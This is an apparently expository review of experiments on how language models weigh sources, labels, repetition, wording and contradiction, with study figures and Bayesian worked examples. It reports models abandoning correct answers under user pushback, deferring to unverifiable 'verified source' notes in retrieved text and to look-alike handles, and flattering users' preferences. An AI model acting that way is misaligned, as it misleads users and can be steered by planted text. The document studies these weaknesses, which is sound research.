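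## Experiments that change only the name or type of the source

Most prompts name a source, such as a newspaper, or describe it, for example as "a domain expert", without stating how accurate it is, so the model has to infer its reliability. Experimenters measure the effect of these labels by changing only the label and keeping the content the same. Most models rank types of source fairly sensibly, favouring government agencies over strangers on social media, and experts over friends. But they also respond to labels that have little to do with accuracy, and some of their preferences are much weaker or stronger than a plausible difference in reliability would justify.

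### How a label swap works

If an assistant picks a product page from one website over a similar page from another, it may have favoured the website, the text or whichever page came first. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) separates these explanations by showing a model the same two items four times, with the real sources and with the sources swapped, each in both orders. The researchers also replace mentions of the original source in the text with "the website", because they could otherwise reveal where the item really came from.

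Showing each pair of items in both orders keeps a habit of picking the first item from looking like a preference for a source, because a model that always picks the first item picks each source exactly half the time. But this habit can hide a real preference. Suppose a source label adds 1 to the log-odds that the model picks an item. Without position bias, the label raises that probability from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. If the model would otherwise pick the first item 95% of the time, the same label adds only 3 points when the labeled item comes first and 8 when it comes second.

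*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swaps the words "high" and "low" in the reliability labels on pieces of evidence and leaves the texts and source names unchanged. A good fact-checker should sometimes change its verdict after such a swap, so a changed verdict shows that the label affected the answer, but not whether it should have.

Labels can also have hardly any effect. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models that had answered a question correctly received a draft with a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini switched from right to wrong on 27% of 64 questions when the draft came from "a teammate", 25% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28% when it had no label, compared with 2% when there was no draft. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 switched less often, again with no clear difference between the labels. The word "unverified"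 should have made the models more careful but apparently didn't, although a modest effect could go undetected in samples this small.

### Invented agencies, newspapers and people

*Whose Facts Win?*, from January 2026, asks models about invented people, buildings and companies, so that the models can't have learned about them in training. A prompt might contain two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim that differ only in her date of birth and in their source. One comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, the other from an anonymous social media user. The invented sources are government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of tables. The models had to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

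The measure compares the answer with and without sources:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer "A", rescaled so that the probabilities of "A" and "B" add up to 1. If a model gives table A 55% without sources, and 70% when A comes from the registry and B from the social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers average this difference over all pairs, in both orders.

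Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Each model's preferences between types of source formed a consistent ranking, and 11 of the 13 models put both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) above both kinds of individual (private individuals and social media users). The researchers combined the rankings with a voting method, which placed government first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. The combined ranking stayed the same when they reworded the instruction, used numbers instead of letters for the answers, or made the sources less prominent.

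They also added the option "Can't be answered". Without sources, that is the right answer, because both tables are equally plausible. Yet nine of the models gave it a probability of 20% or less. Eleven models still ranked the types of source the same way.

This ranking is a reasonable guess about reliability. A civil registry records births, while a stranger on social media probably doesn't know when Sarah Kim was born. The government agencies may have had an extra advantage because the researchers designed them to suit each kind of subject, whereas the newspapers were general.

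It is less clear that the preferences are the right size. If two sources disagree and their answers were equally plausible beforehand, the odds of A should be

odds of A = [r₁ / (1 − r₁)] / [r₂ / (1 − r₂)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the sources behind A and B. With a registry that is right 95% of the time and a user who is right 80% of the time, the odds are 19 / 4 = 4.75, or 83%. The preference should then be about 33 points. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, preferred government agencies to no source by 29.6 points, but to social media users by only 3.4. A preference of 3.4 points would suit a registry that is right 82% of the time and a user who is right 80% of the time. So a model can rank the sources correctly and still treat them almost alike. The ranking is also fragile, since repeating a social media user's table can reverse it.

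### Circulation, followers, age and gender

The researchers then compared sources of the same type. All 13 models tended to prefer newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check whether the models were drawn to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

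Circulation may be a fair hint when a model has no other information about a newspaper, because a larger paper can pay more reporters and has more readers to point out its errors. But the hint is probably weak: if large papers are right 90% of the time and small ones 88%, a model's preference for the large ones should be only about 5 points. Follower counts are even weaker evidence, since people can buy followers or attract them with jokes. Neither figure should matter much once a model has a source's track record.

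Other features had weak effects. Most models slightly preferred local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people. The preference for local newspapers is justified, and perhaps too small, because a local reporter can more easily check facts about a local building. But a doctorate hardly makes someone better at reporting a stranger's date of birth. Nothing suggests that women report such facts more accurately than men, so gender is an irrelevant cue here.

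### Real journals, shops and news outlets

Using real names makes it possible to test whether models' preferences for sources fit the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (February 2026) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and ten open-weight models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. The models chose between two news articles, two research papers or two products that were equivalent except for the source.

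When the task was to choose papers for a university seminar, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. The electronics chain BestBuy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. These preferences are sensible, because a medical journal's reviewers are good judges of medical papers but have no special competence in computer vision. There were exceptions, such as *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, which ranked above a specialised machine translation conference for papers in computational linguistics.

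A model can use a source's reputation only if it recognises the source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave the outlet's name, but in only 53% when it gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. The researchers warn that someone could exploit weak recognition by inventing a handle that looks like a trusted name.

They also replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently preferred journals with a higher h5-index, which is the largest number h such that h of a journal's articles from the past five years have at least h citations each. Some models preferred news outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer when asked directly but more when it chose between articles. Models also often responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year. Since both give the same information,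 at least one of the responses must be wrong, whether or not older outlets are more accurate.

The results for followers seem to conflict with those of *Whose Facts Win?*, where every model preferred sources with more followers. The most likely explanation is that the follower counts covered different ranges. An account with 50 followers is obviously different from one with 500,000, but most established news outlets have large followings, and the difference between 5 million and 50 million indicates little about accuracy.

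### Asking models which source they trust

Asking a model which of two sources is more credible can give a misleading picture of how it uses them. *Whose Facts Win?* tests this with 15 comparisons in each of the 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's choices between tables but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, the two preferences had opposite directions. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people's tables over older people's, but rated older people as more credible.

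The experiments with real names show a similar gap. The standard deviation of the sources' win rates is one measure of how strongly a model distinguishes between them. It is zero if every source wins half its comparisons, and about 29 percentage points if the model always follows one strict ranking. For online shops, Ministral 8B scored 28.8 when asked to rank the shops and 0.4 when choosing between equivalent products from them. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 27.9 and 18.3 on the same tasks. A score near zero doesn't prove that a model was indifferent, because always picking the first product could also produce it. But a developer who only asked Ministral 8B to rank the shops would badly overestimate how much their names affect its choices.

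### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgements). In the prompt, they told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. Advice from each type of source was right half the time.

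The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer without advice and when nine advisers recommended it. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The last two rows show the share of models' changed answers that moved towards the human's.

| | BoolQ | StrategyQA | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without advice (range across models) | 10–12% | 4–11% | 13–38% |
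| Wrong when nine experts were wrong | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| Wrong when nine other models were wrong | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| Changes towards an expert, against a model | 91% | 95% | 81% |
| Changes towards a friend, against a model | 40% | 38% | 28% |

Nine friends had about the same effect as nine other models. But when a friend and another model directly disagreed, models that changed their answer moved towards the other model more often than towards the friend.

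Following the wrong experts may have been reasonable, although Bajaj and Tiganj describe it as harmful conformity. The models had no way to discover that these experts were right only half the time, and nine real experts who agree are usually right. In Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, when the nine advisers were wrong, the log-odds of their answer rose by 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for other models and 2.31 for friends. If advisers are independent, each one who is right with probability r should add ln(r / (1 − r)) to the log-odds. The shifts would then be correct for experts who are right 71% of the time, models that are right 60% of the time and friends who are right 56% of the time. These are modest levels of trust, and 71% is lower than one would expect for experts. Some discount is sensible, because nine experts with the same training may share a mistake.

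The shift was harder to justify when just one expert disagreed with one other model. The log-odds of the expert's answer rose by 2.98, even when the expert was wrong. That increase would be correct if the expert were right 95% of the time and the other model did no better than chance. If the other model were right 80% of the time, the expert would have to be right almost 99% of the time. Expertise should also matter less on BoolQ than on other questions, because the prompt includes the passage that contains the answer, and a friend who reads carefully can find it too.

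The label "human" has no consistent effect by itself. When *Whose Facts Win?* attributed the two tables to "User" and "AI Assistant", smaller models tended to choose the assistant's table and larger models tended to choose the user's, but the Gemma models always favoured the user's. The facts were invented, so neither label gave much reason to prefer one table, and the differences between models probably reflect their training more than any judgement about accuracy.

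### A "verified source" and a user who claims expertise

Newer models can also give great weight to a label that anyone could write. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". The note changed between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer changed the fewest answers, and attributing it to the verified source changed the most. A factual control note in the same format changed at most 2.9%, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the results.

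A user who claimed to be a domain expert had less influence than the verified source in most of the models. But the wording also differed, since the user was only "pretty sure" of the answer. To make the comparison fairer, Kumar and Chopra showed three open-weight models the same quoted claim, attributed to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". The expert source still had more influence, by 20 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B, 34 in OLMo-3.1-32B and 50 in GPT-OSS-20B. The user no longer claimed expertise, so some of the gap is reasonable.

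If the source really had been verified, many of the changed answers would be justified. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to its own answer and 1% to the suggested one. The source is right 90% of the time, and one in twenty of its mistakes would be the suggested answer. By the formula for sources with typical mistakes, the model should raise its probability for the suggested answer to about 65%. A specific answer to an open question is strong evidence because a mistaken source could have given many other answers.

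The word "verified" is the weak point because the note doesn't identify the source or who verified it, and a false web page can contain the same word. Because the label is easy to fake, it deserves much less weight in a retrieved page than in a signed record. Kumar and Chopra's main comparison doesn't vary where the note comes from, so it can't show whether models make this distinction.

They also found that the models process the two labels partly separately. For each label, they calculated how its presence changed a model's average internal activity, then removed that component while the model answered. Removing the component for sources reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1. Removing the component for users reduced it by at most 11 points. A model trained not to give in to users may therefore still give in to a document.

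### Advisers who resemble the model's persona

Developers sometimes tell a model to play a particular person, for example in simulations of social networks. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B favour advisers who resemble the person they are playing. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself. They then gave the model answers from two other agents, one with a persona similar to its own and one with a dissimilar persona.

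When both agents gave wrong answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions, the models adopted the similar agent's answer more often than the dissimilar agent's. The gap grew with the difference in similarity, from 4 to 21 percentage points in GPT-4o, from 1 to 20 in DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 36 in Qwen3-8B. The preference could also keep a model from using correct advice. At the greatest difference in similarity, GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when only the similar agent was right. It answered 58% correctly when only the dissimilar agent was right, only slightly more than the 53% when both were wrong.

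Similarity by itself doesn't make an adviser more accurate, so it seems to be an irrelevant cue, although the personas also contain hints about competence. In an example from Lei and colleagues, the model plays a software engineer, the similar agent is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the dissimilar one is an artist who values intuition. The data scientist is probably the better adviser on many exam questions. Differences in competence can't easily explain the whole effect, because the researchers drew the model's own personas from a varied collection, and a model that plays an artist would have another artist as its similar adviser. A better test would give both advisers the same job and education and vary only whether they share the persona's hobbies or home town.

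A model in this experiment is also playing a character. Real people often favour their own group, so the model may be portraying that habit accurately. Hiding the other agents' personas largely removed the preference, which confirms that the descriptions cause it but doesn't show whether the model is role-playing or misplacing its trust.

GPT-4o showed the strongest favouritism in subjects where its own accuracy was lowest, with a correlation of −0.70 between favouritism and accuracy across 57 subjects. Lei and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the source's identity as a shortcut when questions are hard. A simpler explanation is that, under Bayes' rule, the same shift in log-odds changes more answers when the model is less sure of its own.

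### Why a sensible ranking of types doesn't separate news sites

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models that rank types of source sensibly can still fail to separate good news sites from poor ones. Part of the reason is that a source's name often shows its type. When asked to classify invented sources, the 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* identified the type at least 98% of the time. But the name of an unfamiliar news site doesn't show how often the site is right, so a model must have learned this in training, and models' ratings of real sites match experts' scores only moderately. All 132 sites in Learn2Discern are news sites, so ranking sources by type can't separate them. Preferring popular sites doesn't help either, because popularity and reliability are roughly unrelated in that sample.

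The task also differs. When the facts are invented and the two tables are equally plausible, a model can choose between them only by their sources, so even a slight preference can decide the answer. In Learn2Discern, one site's claim competes with the model's own answer, and most of the claims are wrong by a factor of two or three. In the persona experiments, the source had a much larger effect when the model had to choose between two agents. On MMLU-Pro, when only one agent gave advice, Qwen3-8B adopted a wrong answer from a similar agent 75.5% of the time and the same answer from a dissimilar agent 72.6% of the time. This gap of about 3 points grew to as much as 36 when both agents gave advice.

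## Experiments that change repetition, wording and framing

Repeating or rewording a claim can change a model's answer even when the source and the evidence stay the same. In a January 2026 experiment, a second copy of one social media user's table influenced 13 models almost as much as a matching table from a second user. Models tend to give less weight to hedged claims and hearsay, as they should, but baby talk and angry insistence made false claims more persuasive. The size of some of these effects depends heavily on how the researcher asks for the answer.

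### A second source or a second copy

*Whose Facts Win?* found that models prefer a government agency's table to a social media user's, but that repeating the user's table can reverse this preference. The reversal could mean that models follow the majority of sources, or only that they favour text that appears twice. To test this, the researchers set one agency table against three versions of the opposing evidence and measured how far the models' source preference changed compared with a prompt with one table from one user.

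| Evidence against the agency | Extra source | Extra copy | Average change in preference | Models now favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two users | Yes | Yes | 33.9 points | The users |
| One table, attributed to two users | Yes | No | 6.2 points | The agency |
| Two identical tables, both from one user | No | Yes | 30.0 points | The user |

The models responded almost entirely to the number of tables. If the agency is right 95% of the time and a user 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, the answer of a single user who contradicts the agency should have a 17% probability of being correct. If a second user checks independently and gives the same answer, that probability should rise to 46%, or higher if mistaken users rarely make the same mistake. A rise of about 30 points is therefore reasonable when a second independent user agrees, however many tables the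 prompt uses to present the two users' answers. Showing one user's table twice should not change the probability.

Most models also preferred a table marked "No source available" to one with a named source once the unsourced table appeared twice. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so the source labels still had some influence.

The researchers then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of a copied table more than the effect of a real second source, as it should, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the models' original preferences. People similarly rate a statement as more accurate when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

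These models could not reason before answering. A model that does so might detect that both tables come from the same user. Copies are also harder to recognise on the web, where two sites may paraphrase the same press release without naming it.

### One falsehood, fifty times

A user can also repeat a claim during a conversation. In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, University of Arizona researchers repeated each of 100 false statements to seven models up to 50 times. According to the technology site Digital Trends, GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3% of interactions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in less than 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. The business site Inc. Russia reports that GPT-3.5 agreed with 3 of the 100 statements at first and with 18 by the fiftieth repetition.

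A user who repeats a statement without giving a reason adds almost no evidence, so GPT-3.5 should not have changed its answers. But the user's persistence may not be the only cause, because the prompt also contains the model's earlier replies, and a model that has agreed once may be more likely to agree again. Running a second conversation in which the user asks fifty times whether the statement is true, without asserting it, would help separate the two effects. Some models also switched back and forth on the same statement, which suggests that part of the variation is random.

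Obscure statements made up 18% of the list but 23.4% of the acceptances, so models accepted them at about 1.4 times the rate of other statements. Some difference is reasonable, since models probably hold weaker beliefs about obscure topics.

Newer models have replaced all seven of these, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Such findings can go out of date quickly. Owen Quinn of Stanford University and colleagues retested 50 published model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half had mostly disappeared, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, but the tendency to approve of users' preferences had grown stronger.

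### Wording that should matter

Some wording is evidence of whether a claim is true. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, users who say "I checked" are right 90% of the time and users who say "I heard" are right 60% of the time. A model should then multiply its odds that a claim is true by 9 after "I checked" and by 1.5 after "I heard", so a belief of 30% should rise to 79% in the first case but only to 39% in the second.

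As with a site's fame, confident wording should matter only if confident people are right more often, and baby talk only if people who use it differ in accuracy from others. Even wording that should matter deserves limited weight, because anyone can write "I checked" or "verified".

### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 19 kinds of wording. They took 3,462 facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", replaced each answer with a false one, and used templates to express each false claim in all 19 wordings. They gave these claims to 18 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

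After each claim, the researchers asked two questions in separate prompts: whether London is the capital of France, and whether Paris is. They asked both because some models tend to answer "no" whatever the question. With only the question about London, such a model would seem to reject every false claim. With only the question about Paris, it would seem to accept them all. Du and colleagues therefore counted a claim as accepted only if the model said yes to London and no to Paris, and as rejected only if it gave the opposite answers. Their measure is

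context-following rate = accepted / (accepted + rejected)

The analysis excluded facts that a model got wrong without being given the claim, as well as two models that knew too few of the facts. For the other 16 models, it tested whether each wording ranked higher or lower than expected from a random ordering.

| Wording | Example | Persuasiveness | Should it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook…" | Higher | Yes, if the citation is genuine |
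| Hedge | "…might be London" | Lower | Yes |
| Someone's belief | "My brother believes…" | Lower | Yes |
| Rhetorical question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Lower | Slightly, if it signals doubt |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany…" | Lower | Yes, since it doesn't assert the claim |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is…" | Higher | Only as a request to assume the claim |
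| Reminder | "Remember that London is…" | Higher | No, unless it is an instruction |
| Formal tone | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic…" | Higher | Very little |
| Baby talk | "Okay sweetie, so the capital…" | Higher | No |
| Angry insistence | "Just accept the goddamn truth…" | Higher | No |

The models respond in the right direction to hedges, second-hand beliefs and cited authorities. Their response to tone is harder to justify, although the effect of baby talk may not come from tone alone. One baby-talk example asks where the French king lives and then confirms the answer with "That's right", which is a different argument from the plain statement.

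"I've heard that" and sarcasm should both have reduced persuasiveness, but neither ranked reliably higher or lower than chance. Sarcasm normally implies that the speaker believes the opposite. "Definitely" also made no reliable difference, but that result is more reasonable.

Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models accepted fewer false claims than smaller ones, while the Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions accepted many at every size. Models trained to follow instructions usually accepted fewer false claims than versions trained only to predict text, but this training raised Qwen3-8B's rate by 18 points. In some model families, wording affected larger models more, so a larger model may be harder to persuade overall but depend more on how the user phrases the claim.

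The ranking tests show which wordings work more reliably across models, but not how many more answers they change. The measure also excludes mixed answers. Suppose a model sees 100 claims in each of two wordings. In the first, it accepts 30, rejects 30 and gives mixed answers to 40. In the second, it accepts 40 and rejects 60. The first wording has the higher acceptance rate, 50% against 40%, even though the model accepted fewer claims. Reporting the share of mixed answers for each wording would show whether excluding them affects the ranking.

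### Hearsay and the form of the answer

All of the claims in that experiment were false, so it can't show whether models respond less to true information when it is presented as hearsay. Jhang's experiment, which found smaller updates after "someone said that", used sentences that should move a belief in a known direction. Each item describes a scene and gives a hypothesis about it, with one sentence that supports the hypothesis and one that weakens it. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes this less likely.

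The experiment measures how far a model moves in the right direction:

movement = (probability after the supporting sentence − probability after the weakening sentence) / 2

If a model puts the chance of rain at 85% after a supporting sentence and 45% after a weakening one, its movement is half the difference, or 20 points, regardless of its prior.

Jhang varied whether the prompt introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and whether the model had to give one probability or five, each with a weight. When the model gave five, Jhang used their weighted average as its answer. Jhang tested two of the models on 240 items and the others on 120. The table gives results for seven of the 15 set-ups.

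| Model | Movement: stated as fact, one probability | Lost with "someone said" | Lost with five probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

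The differences for gpt-oss-120b with "someone said" and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with five probabilities are too small to distinguish from zero.

**How much to discount hearsay.** Jhang does not say how large an update should be, because the materials specify only its direction. A simple calculation suggests that the models' discounts for hearsay are plausible. Suppose a sentence should raise a reader's belief from 50% to 80% if it is true, and leave it at 50% if it is false. A reader who thinks an anonymous speaker's remark is 80% likely to be true should then move to 74%, a change 20% smaller than for a known fact. In the 13 set-ups with a clear effect, hearsay reduced movement by about 11% to 37%. By this reasoning, the models treated the remarks as 63% to 89% likely to be true, which seems reasonable for everyday observations.

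But the average combines different results for supporting and weakening sentences. In OLMo-2-7B, hearsay reduced the effect of supporting sentences by 9.7 points and hardly changed the effect of weakening ones. In GPT-6.1 Sol, it reduced the effect of supporting sentences by 2.6 points and of weakening ones by 8.2. A test with only supporting sentences would therefore have suggested that OLMo discounts hearsay much more than GPT-6.1 Sol does, and a test with only weakening sentences would have suggested the opposite. Part of each pattern is a general shift in the model's answers, downwards in OLMo and upwards in GPT-6.1 Sol, that is unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Averaging the two directions removes this shift.

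Hearsay also raised the share of updates in the wrong direction, from 16% to 22% in OLMo-2-7B and from 9% to 12% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of updates as well as their size, perhaps because "someone said" can imply that the speaker has doubts. Random variation could explain some of the rise. When OLMo-2-7B answered the same prompt twice, its two probabilities differed by 7.7 points on average, and noise of this size reverses a small update more easily than a large one.

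Some reversals probably reflect a judgement about the content. In one item about two college football players, a Gemma 4 model lowered the probability of a hypothesis from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated as fact that the players were both 10 years old. When the prompt attributed this claim to someone instead, the model raised the probability to 100%. Dismissing the claim is sensible, since 10-year-olds don't play college football, but doing so should have left the probability near 80%.

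**One probability or five.** Asking for five probabilities instead of one reduced the share of extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) in all 15 set-ups. The share fell from 42% to 5% in OLMo-2-7B and from 25% to 14% in GPT-6.1 Sol. With fewer extreme answers, supporting evidence has more room to visibly change the probabilities.

In small models, however, asking for five probabilities instead of one also hid much of the response to evidence. OLMo's movement in response to evidence fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points, a drop almost three times as large as the one for hearsay. When asked for one probability, OLMo gave the same number before and after 29% of the sentences. When asked for five, it did so about 1% of the time, but moves in the wrong direction rose from about 16% to 40%, so the new format replaced many unchanged answers with noise. An experimenter who asked one model for a single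 probability and another for five could easily mistake the effect of the format for a difference between the models.

The measured movement also depends on how the researcher combines the five probabilities. In gpt-oss-120b, the same replies give a movement of 19.3 points with the highest-weighted probability, 15.3 with the weighted average, and 11.7 with the plain average.

Asking a model for a few sentences of reasoning before it gives a single probability can also change how much hearsay seems to affect its answer. Jhang tested two older models on 30 items and measured how often a supporting sentence raised the probability more than a weakening one did (chance is 50%). Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini scored 91% for stated facts and 82% for hearsay. Reasoning narrowed the gap, with scores of 94% and 90%. In GPT-4o mini, the gap widened slightly, from 3 to 5 points. With so few items, neither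 change is firm evidence of a general effect.

### When the model answers a different question

A model may also seem to mishandle a claim because it misunderstands what the researcher is asking. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. They used 500 true and 500 false claims, and 18 expressions in place of "I believe".

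With "I believe", the models answered correctly 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain", but with "I seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better on false claims. The size and direction of the gap depended on the expression, so testing only one could have given a misleading result.

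The main cause seems to be that the models checked whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. In a sample of their written reasoning, answers to false claims were right 25% of the time when the model had mainly checked the facts, and 76% of the time otherwise. Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation by changing the instructions. For expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", the models answered correctly for 48% of the false claims with the original prompt, 81% when the prompt told them not to check the facts, and 37% when it required them to check. Most of the apparent inability therefore came from misreading the task. Some weakness remained, since accuracy for "I vaguely remember" reached only 62% even when the prompt told the models not to check.

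The opposite misreading could affect experiments on updating. A model that has just read "Suppose London is the capital of France" may answer yes to "Is London the capital of France?" because it treats the question as being about the supposition. Experimenters would then count the model as having accepted a falsehood, even though it would still answer "Paris" if asked about the real world. "Suppose" invites this reading more than "My brother believes" does, so results for the two wordings may differ partly because the model is answering different questions. Experimenters could check this by repeating the test with a question explicitly about the real world.

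## Experiments in which a model has answered and is then contradicted

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user contradicts it. Whether this is bad updating depends partly on how readily they give up wrong answers. In an October 2026 test of seven models, five gave in more than half the time when the user was wrong, and only the two GPT-6 models clearly favoured users who were right. Other experiments suggest that much of this deference has little to do with pleasing the user, because models follow textbooks and experts even more readily.

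### What a count of abandoned answers leaves out

UNESCO and University College London presented a typical test at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. The researchers asked 15 models about climate science, then disputed their correct answers or introduced plausible but made-up claims. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly, but repeated disputes lowered their accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, and all 15 eventually agreed with false claims.

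News outlets disagree about what the report's most quoted figure means, that models changed their position at the first mild disagreement eight times out of ten. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* presents it as the share of correct answers that models abandoned, while IBTimes UK presents it as the share of changes to a wrong answer that came at the first challenge. The second reading fits the other figures better, because losing 80% of correct answers would have cut accuracy from 90% to 18%. If that reading is right, the first mild objection lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 percentage points, or about three in ten of the models' correct answers.

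For well-established facts, that is clearly too many. A user's mild disagreement is almost no evidence against carbon dioxide being the main driver of climate change, so a well-informed model should hardly change its view. The fabrications are somewhat different because they at least resemble evidence. Hindustan Times also reports that the models were only 75% accurate when asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted established science, so some of them may have changed their answers because they misjudged the evidence.

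The number of right answers a model abandons can't show whether it is open to correction, because a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score. Suppose one model gives up 10% of its right answers when users contradict them and corrects 10% of its wrong answers when users point out the error, while another gives up 40% and corrects 90%. The first model keeps more of its right answers only because it rarely changes any answer, right or wrong. On difficult questions, a model should also be unsure of some of its right answers, and giving those up after good advice is not a mistake.

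### Seeing one's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a model's earlier answer from the effect of later advice in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions with two options, such as whether the town of Ban Pa Sak lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3. In a second prompt, they told Gemma that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. This adviser's answer was the same as Gemma's, the opposite, or blanked out.

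The second prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". This comparison would be impossible with people because they remember what they said. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer token, rescaled to match how often the model was right.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if it couldn't see its first answer and 39% of the time if it could. When the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma changed roughly 12% of the answers it couldn't see and none of those it could. Just seeing the answer left Gemma's confidence about 21 percentage points too high.

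This extra confidence is unjustified, because the displayed answer contains no information about latitudes that Gemma didn't already have. An earlier answer could be useful evidence if a model had worked it out at length and could no longer see the working, but Gemma had answered immediately. Gemma also didn't simply copy the displayed answer. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 75% of the time when that answer was wrong and 9% of the time when it was right.

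When an experiment measures a model's prior and posterior in the same conversation, seeing the prior can therefore lead the model to keep its posterior close to it. The result also fits Kumaran's later finding that a model's reported confidence is a better predictor of whether it will keep its answer than of whether the answer is right.

### Too much weight for opposing advice

Because the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how much an ideal Bayesian observer's confidence would change. Suppose a model is 75% confident in option B, so the odds of B are 3 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time names option A. Those odds should then fall to 3 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.29, or a probability of 56%. The model should become much less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser names B instead, the model's confidence should rise to 87.5%.

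When Gemma could not see its first answer, its updates were on average 2.58 times as large as the ideal observer's after opposing advice and 1.10 times as large after supporting advice. In the example, an update 2.58 times as large as the ideal observer's would lower the model's confidence from 75% to 27%, so it would switch to A.

The gap between 2.58 and 1.10 probably overstates how differently the model treats opposition and support. Confidence can't rise above 100%, so a model that starts at 75% has much more room to overreact downwards. If it treated the 70% accurate adviser as 90% accurate in both cases, its confidence would fall to 25% after disagreement, which is 2.7 times the correct change, and rise to 96% after agreement, which is 1.7 times the correct change. The measured ratio for support was only 1.10, below that 1.7, so some of the asymmetry is probably real.

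The points at which Gemma switched are easier to interpret, because with two options an ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's confidence in its first answer. The table shows the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time, again with its first answer hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
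|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
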